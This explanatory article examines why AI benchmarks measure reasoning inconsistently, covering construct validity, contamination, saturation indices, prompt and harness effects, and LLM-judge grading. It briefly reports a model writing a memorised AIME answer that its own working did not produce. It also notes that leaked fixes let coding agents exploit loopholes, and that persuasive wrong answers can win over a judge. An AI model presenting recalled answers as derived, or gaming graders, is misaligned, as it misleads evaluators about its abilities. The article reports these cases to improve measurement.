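# Why AI evaluation lacks consistent benchmarks, and how evaluators tell reasoning from recall

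## What a benchmark score is, and what recall and reasoning mean

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same tasks, or items, to several AI models and compare the scores, and developers quote the results when they release a new model. The scores have names such as "mathematical reasoning" and "general knowledge", but evaluators disagree about which tasks deserve those names, how to run the tests and what a high score shows. The disagreement is hardest to settle for reasoning, because developers train language models on so much text that a model can often produce from memory an answer that the question's author expected it to work out.

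### From construct to claim

Nobody can observe reasoning ability directly, so a test designer has to measure something observable instead. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes the steps. The designer names a construct, meaning the ability under test, and picks a task to represent it. A scoring rule turns the answers into a number, which is then used to support a claim about the construct. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports that claim.

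Their worked example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems from 2021. Its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer grade-school word problems with a short free response, and the scoring rule is exact match, so a model earns credit only if its final answer equals the reference answer. In one such problem, a teacher might buy three boxes of twelve pencils and give away eight, and the model must work out how many remain. A model that answers 28 gets the point, but one that sets the problem up correctly and gets the wrong answer because it miscalculates 3 × 12 gets none. The resulting claim is that a model with a higher share of correct answers is better at multi-step mathematical reasoning.

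Bean and colleagues find several weaknesses in GSM8K. Its word problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, and a single score cannot show which of these failed. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator, so results depend partly on whether later testers do the same. Models have also scored markedly lower on new questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues take this as a likely sign of contamination, which means that a model's training data included test items or close copies of them. They still judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics. Their main worry is that readers use a result on "math problems" to draw conclusions about "logical reasoning" in general.

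### Stored knowledge, prompts and traces

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, usually billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well.

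Training stores facts in a model's weights, also called parameters. Researchers call these facts parametric knowledge to distinguish them from information in the prompt. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) separates the two with a false statement. Its prompt says that Paris is the capital of Italy, then has the model complete "Paris is the capital of". A model that continues with "Italy" has copied from the prompt, while one that continues with "France" has drawn on its weights. Models are not consistent about which source they use. After a statement that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, the small model Phi-1.5 still gave English. A question with the relevant passage attached therefore largely tests reading, while the same question without the passage tests recall.

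Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called the trace or chain of thought, before the final answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) writes this as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M receives a prompt x and context C and returns a trace T and an answer A. In an example from *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024), the prompt was (7 − 4) × 7. The model wrote that 7 − 4 = 3, then that 3 × 7 = 21, and answered 21.

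A reasoning trace can help a model recall facts, so even a long trace does not prove that the model reasoned. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving short factual questions to models whose traces can be turned on or off. In one of the two question sets, about 90% of the items need only a single fact and so require almost no reasoning. The traces still raised the share of correct answers. Part of the gain came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced the trace of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on that set was 26.2%, against 20.6% with no trace. Most of the gain came from related facts that the model wrote down before answering.

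### Memorization, comprehension and reasoning

Testers need narrower terms than the everyday words "remembering" and "reasoning". *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes three categories, memorization, comprehension and reasoning, and gives sample items for each.

In their scheme, memorization is the ability to reproduce training text almost word for word. It usually fails when the wording changes more than slightly. Their example comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. The test-taker must name the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, which is "appeal to ignorance". Someone who had never seen that label could hardly derive it from the question.

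Comprehension here means answering from learned associations between words and facts, which requires much less than understanding in the ordinary sense. The associations still work when a question is reworded, but using them takes no step-by-step search. In one item from CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday questions, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options are a race track, populated areas, the desert, an apartment and a roadblock. The link between "people" and "populated" is enough to pick the right answer.

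Reasoning is needed when an immediate association isn't enough to answer a question. Nwadike and colleagues define it as searching for intermediate concepts that connect the concepts in the question to those in the answer. Their sample item, from the logic benchmark LogiQA, describes a report on a special education programme that raised the chances of later school success for children aged three to five. The report concludes that a similar programme would do the same for all children, and the model has to find the option that exposes the flaw. One option is that a national programme would cost public money, which is true but irrelevant. The correct option is that the investigators had unknowingly included many children who had earlier schooling of another kind. To see why that matters, a reader has to notice that the earlier schooling could explain the children's success, and then that the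 report's conclusion no longer follows.

Nwadike and colleagues define search formally. From the question x, the model reaches a first state, s₁ = f₁(x), and each later state comes from the one before it, sₜ = fₜ(sₜ₋₁). The process stops at the first state that satisfies a stopping test, H(x, sₖ) = 1. Both the next step and the number of steps depend on what the model has found so far, so a recipe of exactly five steps would not qualify. A single run of a model passes through a fixed number of layers, and they argue from complexity theory that it cannot carry out a search of unlimited length. The model can carry out such a search in a written trace, which is part of their case for grading the steps as well as the answer.

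The boundaries are less firm than the definitions suggest. If a model can name the appeal to ignorance however the tester words the question, it is not repeating a string of text, and by these definitions it shows comprehension. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) similarly distinguishes "factual recall" from memorization, because a model may answer a factual question by retrieving the answer, using general knowledge or reasoning. Recall is the wider term and covers anything a model produces from knowledge stored in its parameters, whether or not it keeps the original wording.

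Whether a question tests recall or reasoning also depends as much on the model's training as on the question. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model trained on 3 problems in the style of GSM8K and another trained on 10,000. The next such problem may require search from the first model but be almost automatic for the second. By the same logic, the LogiQA item would test memory in any model whose training data included it.

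Other researchers classify these abilities differently. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), defines reasoning as drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles or making inferences. It lists memory as a separate ability and puts planning under "executive functions", although it describes planning as building and pruning a kind of decision tree, which looks much like the search that Nwadike and colleagues call reasoning. The framework normally excludes automatic pattern matching from reasoning, yet it evaluates systems by what they accomplish and ignores how they do it, so it is hard to see how a tester could rule out pattern matching.

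*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines "on-the-spot reasoning" as solving new problems that learned habits alone cannot solve. It includes planning in this category but gives separate scores for general knowledge, retrieval of stored knowledge and mathematical ability.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, rejects the word "reasoning" for what language models do. Højer describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a mapping from each context to a set of probabilities for the next token. Training rewards the model for matching its data and does not enforce logical consistency. Højer therefore attributes logical-looking output to regularities in the data and would call the process "inference". The kernel description does not rule out reasoning, because it fits any program that produces text one token at a time from a limited context, including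 one that writes flawless proofs. The point about training is stronger, and it suggests a test. Rewording a question without changing its logic should barely change the model's probabilities. Højer proposes measuring how much they do change, which is informative whether or not the process is called reasoning.

### One sum, several routes

Suppose a tester asks a model for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The answer, 5,050, is in many textbooks, so the model may simply recall it. If the tester changes 100 to 137, the answer becomes 9,453, which appears in far fewer places, and the model will most likely have to work it out. It could add the numbers one at a time. It could pair 1 with 137, 2 with 136 and so on, giving 68 pairs that each sum to 138, with 69 left over. Or it could recall the formula n(n + 1)/2 and calculate the answer for n = 137. All three methods give 9,453, so they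 earn the same point under exact-match scoring.

Whether using the formula counts as reasoning depends on the definition. It does for Burnell and colleagues, who include calculation under mathematical reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues would class it as mathematical ability, because a learned formula is the kind of habit their reasoning tests are meant to get past. On a strict reading of the search definition, only finding the right formula involves search, because multiplying and then halving is a fixed procedure. Under any of these definitions, the model used a remembered formula to work out a number it had probably never seen.

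There is some evidence that models do work this way. Ruis and colleagues studied two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using a sample of 5 million documents from their training data. For each of 80 questions, they estimated how much each document had raised or lowered the probability of the model's response. The answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions it almost never did, even when the answer was somewhere in the sample. Instead, the influential documents often showed a method, as a formula or as computer code, and a document that influenced the response to one question tended to influence responses to others of the same type. This evidence is limited because the models were modest by later standards, the mathematics was simple (two-step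 arithmetic, slopes and linear equations), and the sample covered only part of the training data.

*Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which models were given added text containing either facts, such as definitions, formulas and theorems, or procedures, such as plans for breaking a problem down and ways of checking a solution. Both improved the models' results, and the procedures generally helped more. Facts mattered somewhat more on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, probably because knowing a definition is almost enough to answer some of those questions. If added facts and procedures raise scores on reasoning problems, then those scores partly measure how much of that material a model can already recall unaided.

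Wrong answers are just as ambiguous as right ones. A model may recall the formula incorrectly as n(n − 1)/2, carry out every step correctly and arrive at 9,316. Another may recall the formula correctly but make a mistake in the multiplication. Exact match gives both a zero, though one model lacks a fact and the other made a mistake in its working. To tell these failures apart, an evaluator has to test recall and reasoning separately. The evaluator can test recall by asking for the formula with no sources to consult, then test reasoning by putting the formula in the prompt and checking how the model applies it.

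## Deciding what to test

An evaluator who wants to test recall and reasoning separately must first decide what counts as each. Benchmark designers define the two differently, and some never write their definitions down. As a result, two benchmarks described as reasoning tests can rank the same models differently, even when both run correctly.

### Kinds of validity

Construct validity comes from psychology, where testers needed a way to judge measures of traits such as personality. No single number expresses it. A designer has to gather several kinds of evidence, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the usual list to AI. Four kinds matter here:

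- A test has content validity if its items cover the whole construct. A reasoning benchmark that contains only arithmetic word problems leaves out the judging of arguments.
- It has predictive validity if its scores forecast performance outside the test. Models that do well on logic puzzles should also be better at finding the gap in a real legal argument.
- It has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same construct. A model that leads on one reasoning benchmark should usually do well on the next.
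- It has discriminant validity if its scores differ from those on tests of other constructs. If models rank in exactly the same order on a reasoning benchmark and a trivia quiz, the benchmark may be measuring knowledge.

A benchmark can do well on one of these and badly on another. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. The index may still predict which of two models will do such work better, but ranking first does not mean that a model can do the job.

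Convergent and discriminant validity are easier to check because researchers only need to compare scores across many models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does this for 56 benchmarks.

### How often designers define their construct

Bean and colleagues began their review with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. The reviewers then answered the same questions about each benchmark's definition, tasks, scoring and claims. Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks.

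Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the construct has many possible definitions or no clear one. This implies that about 22% of the benchmarks had no definition, 37% had a contested one, and 41% had a widely agreed one.

The tasks were often far from ordinary use. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a plain-language request. Another 28.5% used only constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. Even an author's suggestion that the design captured what users want could meet the reviewers' standard for evidence, so the share of designers who tested validity with data is probably smaller.

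The decimals make these percentages look more exact than they are. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement had a mean kappa of .524, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, .524 would mean that the reviewers gave the same answer about 76% of the time. Experts can easily disagree about whether a definition is "contested", so 47.8% is best read as "roughly half".

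The sample also includes only papers from the six conferences through 2024, so it omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The review describes academic practice well up to that point, but it cannot show whether designers have improved since.

### Two meanings of reasoning

Designers who define an ability differently tend to choose different test items. Suppose two designers are each building a benchmark of "logical reasoning" using problems about deliveries. One adopts the definition in Google DeepMind's framework, which centres on drawing valid conclusions. A suitable item would be "Every parcel in the van is insured, and no insured parcel is fragile. Is any parcel in the van fragile?" The answer is no, and it follows from the premises in two steps. The designer could make the test harder by adding premises, or by using premises that are false in real life so that real-world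 knowledge doesn't help.

The other designer follows Nwadike and colleagues in defining reasoning as search. By that definition, the insurance question is a weak test because a model that has seen many similar questions can answer it by a fixed routine. This designer might instead ask how to divide six parcels weighing 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 12 kilograms between two vans so that the loads are equal. Each van must carry 21 kilograms. A solver might start with 12 and 7, find that no remaining parcel weighs 2, and go back. Combining 12 with 9 works, as does combining 12 with 6 and 3. Nobody can know in advance how many attempts a solver will need.

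A model could do well on the insurance questions and badly on the loading problems, and both results would be reported as "logical reasoning". Neither designer has made a mistake, because they define reasoning differently. Much of the loading problem counts as planning, a separate ability, in the DeepMind framework, while the insurance question hardly involves reasoning under the search definition.

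Developers use the word "reasoning" just as loosely. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected 52 benchmarks from the official results of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models and sorted them into seven types of reasoning. One type is reading comprehension and question answering, and another covers safety, tool use and instruction following. Within each type, scores tended to rise and fall together. This is only weak evidence of convergent validity, because newer models generally did better on all the types, and that alone would make the scores rise together.

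### Choosing the items

Even a designer with a clear definition can't test every problem that fits it, so a benchmark uses a sample to support a claim about all of them. Bean and colleagues give the example of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. Contestants may not use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy by hand, and a benchmark that reuses the questions inherits those numbers. One problem might require 24 × 35, when a problem with the same structure could require 48,317 × 90,266. Language models have more trouble with large numbers, so scores on the contest problems give little evidence of how well a model would do on the second kind.

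How much this matters depends on what the test is meant to measure. If the designer wants to know whether a model can find the right approach to a problem, easy numbers help because they keep multiplication errors from affecting the score. If the claim is that the model can solve mathematical problems as they arise in engineering or accounting, the sample omits much of what it should represent.

Convenience sampling means taking whatever items are at hand, and 12.3% of the benchmarks in the review relied on it entirely. A better method is to describe the range of possible problems, then draw from all of it. For school mathematics, a designer might group problems by topic, number of steps and size of the numbers, then pick some at random from each group. A small set chosen this way can support a claim better than a large set chosen for convenience. Adding more items doesn't fix a lopsided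 sample. For example, if a designer asks a language model for a thousand new problems in the style of AIME, they will probably have convenient numbers too.

### Systems with no fixed use

A chess program is built only to play chess, so its developers can test it by having it play. Developers of general-purpose AI systems deliberately leave the range of uses open. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes it hard to say precisely what a test should measure, and that evaluators have responded with vague targets such as "general intelligence". Without a specific use to test for, the designer has to choose which tasks will represent the whole range.

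Cost also leads evaluators to choose tasks that are easy to mark. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give this as one reason why benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's economic effects. They tested models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Such tests take more work to run than most standard benchmarks, which helps explain why there are few of them.

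Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* shows what a test requires when relevance is the priority. Its 240 projects were gathered from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork and took the human professionals a median of 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work, such as a video, a 3D model or an architectural plan. Trained experts compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

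Convenience shaped even this index's sample. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and excludes projects that require contact with the client or months of follow-up, so tutoring and customer service are missing. It also can't isolate reasoning, because reviewers attributed 17.6% of failures to technical problems such as corrupt or unusable files, which may have had nothing to do with how well the agent reasoned.

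### Saturation

Designers also have to choose new tests every year or two, because models outgrow the old ones. FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems with known answers, which can take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026. A top score of 94% leaves little room to measure differences between the leading models.

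This loss of separating power is called saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated only if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are close but still low, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better kind of model may spread the scores out again.

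To measure closeness, they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ and divide the gap by its expected random error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m]

Here m is the number of items the test is treated as having. The saturation index is S = exp(−R²), which is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. Saturation was high or very high (an index of at least 0.7) for 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

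That count depends heavily on m. Akhtar and colleagues set it to the square root of the real number of items, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. If the best model scores 90% on a 400-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 86%, setting m = 20 gives an index of 0.86, which counts as highly saturated. Setting m = 400, the usual choice for 400 independent questions, gives 0.05, which counts as low saturation. When the researchers used the real number of items for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking from least to most saturated stayed much the same, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. The ranking is therefore more dependable than the claim that nearly half are saturated. The index also measures only how close the scores are, so it can be high for a benchmark on which progress has stagnated.

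Keeping the test questions secret made no clear difference to saturation, though only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. When the researchers considered all the factors together, age and a small number of test questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

Saturation can be good news, because if a test is valid and the leading models all score near the top, they have mastered the task. FrontierMath looks like a case of this. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has most of the solutions, which raises the suspicion that its models had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a check on an earlier OpenAI model that had reached 50% on the main set. The model solved 52% of the problems outside Epoch's held-out set and 42% of those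 in it, but on the hardest tier it solved 25% of the problems outside the held-out set and 55% of those in it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Results from outside the test are more telling. Todd notes that by October 2026 AI systems had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, for which there were no answers to remember.

The Remote Labor Index gives a different picture of the same period. When it launched in October 2025, the best automation rate on its freelance projects was 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5, with better supporting software around the model, had reached 15.8% by July 2026, a roughly sixfold rise in about nine months. Someone who followed only FrontierMath in 2026 would have seen AI approach the top of the scale, but would have missed both this growth and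 the fact that the agent still fell short on 84% of the freelance projects.

Once a benchmark saturates, developers tend to stop reporting it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, although both were standard tests a few years earlier. Developers now prefer harder tests such as GPQA Diamond. They may also drop a test because it is expensive or unflattering, and an outsider usually can't tell which reason applied. Whatever the reason, an old model and a new one may have no test in common.

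Deveci and Ataman found the same turnover in 2025. Models had passed 80% on 27 of their 52 benchmarks, and 23 of the other 25 dated from 2024 or 2025. Scores often fell again on a new, harder test. That drop could mean that contamination had raised the old scores, or just that the new questions were harder. If the new test also defines reasoning differently, that could also explain the drop, and the scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

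### Defining the construct first

Bean and colleagues recommend that designers write down a precise definition of what they want to measure, including what it leaves out, before they choose any tasks. Where no agreed definition exists, they suggest stating what the concept is not, for example that repeating memorized answers is not reasoning. If the concept has parts, each part should have its own score.

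For GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, this would mean labelling each problem by how much reading and how much logic it demands. The model could also answer with an expression, such as 3 × 12 − 8 for the pencil problem, and the scoring software would calculate the result. A model that understood the problem would then get the point even if it tends to get 3 × 12 wrong.

They also advise testing any required knowledge separately and adjusting the scores for it. Suppose each of 100 questions can be answered only by using a particular fact. Model A recalls 60 of the facts and answers 54 questions correctly, while Model B recalls 90 and answers 63. B has the higher raw score, but A correctly answers 90% of the questions whose facts it recalls, and B only 70%. If the benchmark is supposed to measure reasoning, these rates favor ranking A first. The adjustment can mislead, though, because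 the 60 questions whose facts A recalls may be easier than the rest. A fairer comparison would use only questions whose facts both models recall, or supply the facts to both.

One objection is that some constructs have no agreed definition. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) notes that one term can mean different things to different people and for different purposes. A hospital that asks for good "reasoning" may want a system that weighs symptoms sensibly when the evidence is incomplete, whereas a logician may care only whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The paper also calls many benchmarks largely useless because their designers offer no evidence of validity. That goes too far, because a benchmark can be valid even if its designer hasn't shown that it is, and other researchers can check it later.

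Weidinger and colleagues respond to the objection by proposing to refine the definition and the measure together, as scientists did with temperature before they had fully defined it. Early thermometers gave inconsistent readings, so their makers looked for a more reliable liquid. Scientists later learned more about what temperature is by trying to calibrate thermometers.

Their other example, car safety, gives less reason to hope that better measurement will settle what reasoning is. In Europe, the definition of a "crashworthy" car grew to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. That change required a decision about whom a car should protect, which better crash tests could not have settled. Reasoning probably resembles both cases. Data from many models can show whether planning and logical inference rise and fall together, but whether planning belongs in a score called "reasoning"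 also depends on what its users need to know.

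## How test conditions and scoring change the result

Two evaluators can agree on what to measure, use the same benchmark and still report different scores for the same model. Each evaluator still has to decide how to word the prompt, which tools the model may use, how long it may think, and how to read and grade its answer. These choices make up the protocol, and changing just one can move a score by more than the gap between two competing models.

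### One model, three scores on MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower there on MMLU, the multiple-choice academic exam, than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains the difference by comparing three test programs. On the same questions, the largest model, LLaMA-65B, scored 63.7% with one program, 63.6% with another and 48.8% with the third.

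One MMLU item asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The correct option is A, "via protein transporters called GLUT4". The three programs worded their prompts almost identically, apart from details such as whether the word "Question:" came first. They differed more in how they obtained an answer:

- The original MMLU code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and took the highest.
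- HELM, a program from Stanford University, had the model write its answer. If the most probable next token was "The", the model got no credit, even if it ranked A above the other three letters.
- The Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each with its letter and text. It added up the logarithms of the token probabilities, so the length and wording of each option affected the result.

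| Model | Original code | HELM | Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B scores more than six points higher than Falcon-40B with HELM but almost four points lower with the Harness. Adding a constant would not convert one program's scores into another's, because the Harness lowered the scores of the stronger models but raised that of GPT-NeoX. The other programs put GPT-NeoX close to the 25% expected from guessing. Contributors later changed the Harness to match the original code.

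According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, scores from nominally identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) notes that Google reported an MMLU score of 71.8% for Gemini, while outside researchers got 65.22%. Developers often published too little about their prompts for anyone to recreate the test.

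### From the prompt to the answer

Prompt wording now matters less than it used to, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four programs that run GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and each uses a different prompt. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with several prompts and also varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. Epoch AI also found that most developers' own GPQA scores are close to its own. An exception was a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic reported 65%, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs and suspected that the settings differed.

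Testers of older models usually put five answered questions before each MMLU question. These examples showed the model how to reply with one of the four letters, which made it less likely to start with a word such as "The" instead. None of the four GPQA prompts includes examples, since current models can usually follow a written instruction about format. Anyone comparing an old model with a new one has to decide whether to give both the examples.

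Tools can change what an item measures. If a model may search the web for how glucose enters a muscle cell, its answer is no longer evidence of knowledge stored in its weights. Tools can also raise scores on questions whose answers a model cannot look up. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* reports scores of 73.9% without tools and 77.3% with them on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images.

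Internet access is a particular problem on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks that give a model a real software project and a description of a problem to fix. The human developers' fix may be online or in the project's later history. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reran a multilingual version with the history hidden and nearly all internet access blocked. The stricter conditions changed Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than 1 point and Claude Opus 4.8's by 9.1 points. A loophole can therefore distort a comparison even when every model can use it.

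A model working as an agent also needs a scaffold, or harness, the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Epoch found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that human engineers had checked.

The computing resources available to a model can also change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose 89 tasks require a model to work through typed commands. Anthropic varied the resource limits while keeping the model and harness fixed. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the benchmark's specifications strictly enforced. Up to about three times the specified amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes on tasks that the model would have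 failed anyway. Beyond that, they let the model solve more tasks.

One of those tasks involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing many Python packages, which works on a machine with plenty of memory, but a smaller machine runs out before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The memory limit the tester chose therefore affects which approach succeeds. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of gaps below 3 points on such benchmarks unless the setups are known to match. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the limits in version 4.0.

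Scores can also depend on how much a model is allowed to think before it answers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at low effort, 61.1% at medium and 65.4% at maximum. But on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, the same model scored lower at maximum effort (59.5%) than at high effort (62.7%).

The settings a tester chooses may not reach the model. Many evaluators use open models through outside hosting companies. Epoch found that Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning setting for gpt-oss when requests came through an intermediary. The model therefore performed the same at the low, medium and high settings. Other hosts returned empty or truncated replies. Unless the tester checks for such faults, they look like failures of the model.

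The number of attempts matters as well. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it for one item, a tester runs the model n times and counts the c attempts that pass. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* gives the formula:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts failed. If a model passes 3 of 10 attempts, its pass@1 is 30%, but its pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 71%. The benchmark score is the average over all items.

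Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pass@1 of 76% and a pass@3 of 85% on part of SWE-bench Verified, with the same harness. Pass@3 counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, which is useful to a programmer who can run three solutions and keep the one that works. A pass@3 score would mislead someone who asks a medical question three times and cannot tell which answer is right.

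### Reading and grading the answer

Scoring software has to find the answer in the model's reply. For GPQA, it typically searches for a pattern such as "Answer: A". If the model writes "Option A is correct" instead, a strict pattern won't match and the model gets no credit, even if A is right.

Grading the extracted answer by exact match takes little effort and gives the same result every time, but it marks "one half" wrong if the reference is 0.5. It can also give full credit for an answer that the model did not work out. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* includes the model's solution to a problem from AIME, the secondary-school mathematics contest. The model arrived at the fraction 27,903/32,768 and had only to add the numerator and denominator, which make 60,671. Instead it wrote 237, the correct answer to the problem. Anthropic suspects the model had memorized the answer.

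Coding benchmarks usually run tests on the model's code, and these tests can be too strict or too lenient. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that a sound solution can fail because the model renamed a method that the tests call. Code can also pass despite faults that tests cannot easily judge. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, gives documentation as an example in its *Research Update* (2025). METR later had the maintainers of software projects review code that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected many of the submissions. The models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually get to revise their work after feedback, so the result does not show how the models would compare with people under normal conditions.

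Defects in a benchmark can distort scores without changing the ranking much. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including some in the programs that check solutions. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents, but the order of the agents barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). The old scores were therefore fairly reliable for comparing agents, though they were a poor measure of how much of the work an agent could do.

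When no fixed rule can grade an answer, evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether the answer is correct or how good it is. A judge can recognize that "one half" equals 0.5 and can mark thousands of essays against a list of criteria. But it can misjudge answers on subjects where it is weak, and it may favor long answers or text that resembles its own. When it compares two answers, their order can influence its choice.

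The instructions given to a grading model can also change a score. Anthropic regraded GPT-5's existing answers on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of finding information in a collection of documents, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a new grading prompt. GPT-5's score rose from 70.12% to 72.89%, the same as Claude Opus 4.5's. With the original grades, Claude Opus 4.5 would have seemed almost 3 points better. Anthropic says the new prompt rejected fewer correct answers, but the higher score alone cannot show that, since an overly lenient grader would also raise it.

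A judge's mistakes can reverse the ranking of two models when it favors one model's wrong answers over the other's. Suppose a judge rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time scores 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 78%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 86.5%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.5, but the better model stays ahead. If a third model is right only 78% of the time but writes so persuasively that the judge accepts 30% of its wrong answers, it scores 80.7% and overtakes the model that is right 80% of the time.

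So an evaluator needs to know whether the judge makes the same mistakes about every model. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. That sample should include answers from every model being compared, or the check could miss mistakes that affect only some models.

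### Identical conditions or best performance

The same guidance advises evaluators to grade all models by the same criteria, but it doesn't require the models to answer under identical conditions. A prompt or harness that suits one model may limit another's performance. Drawing out a model's best performance, called elicitation, often requires different conditions for different models.

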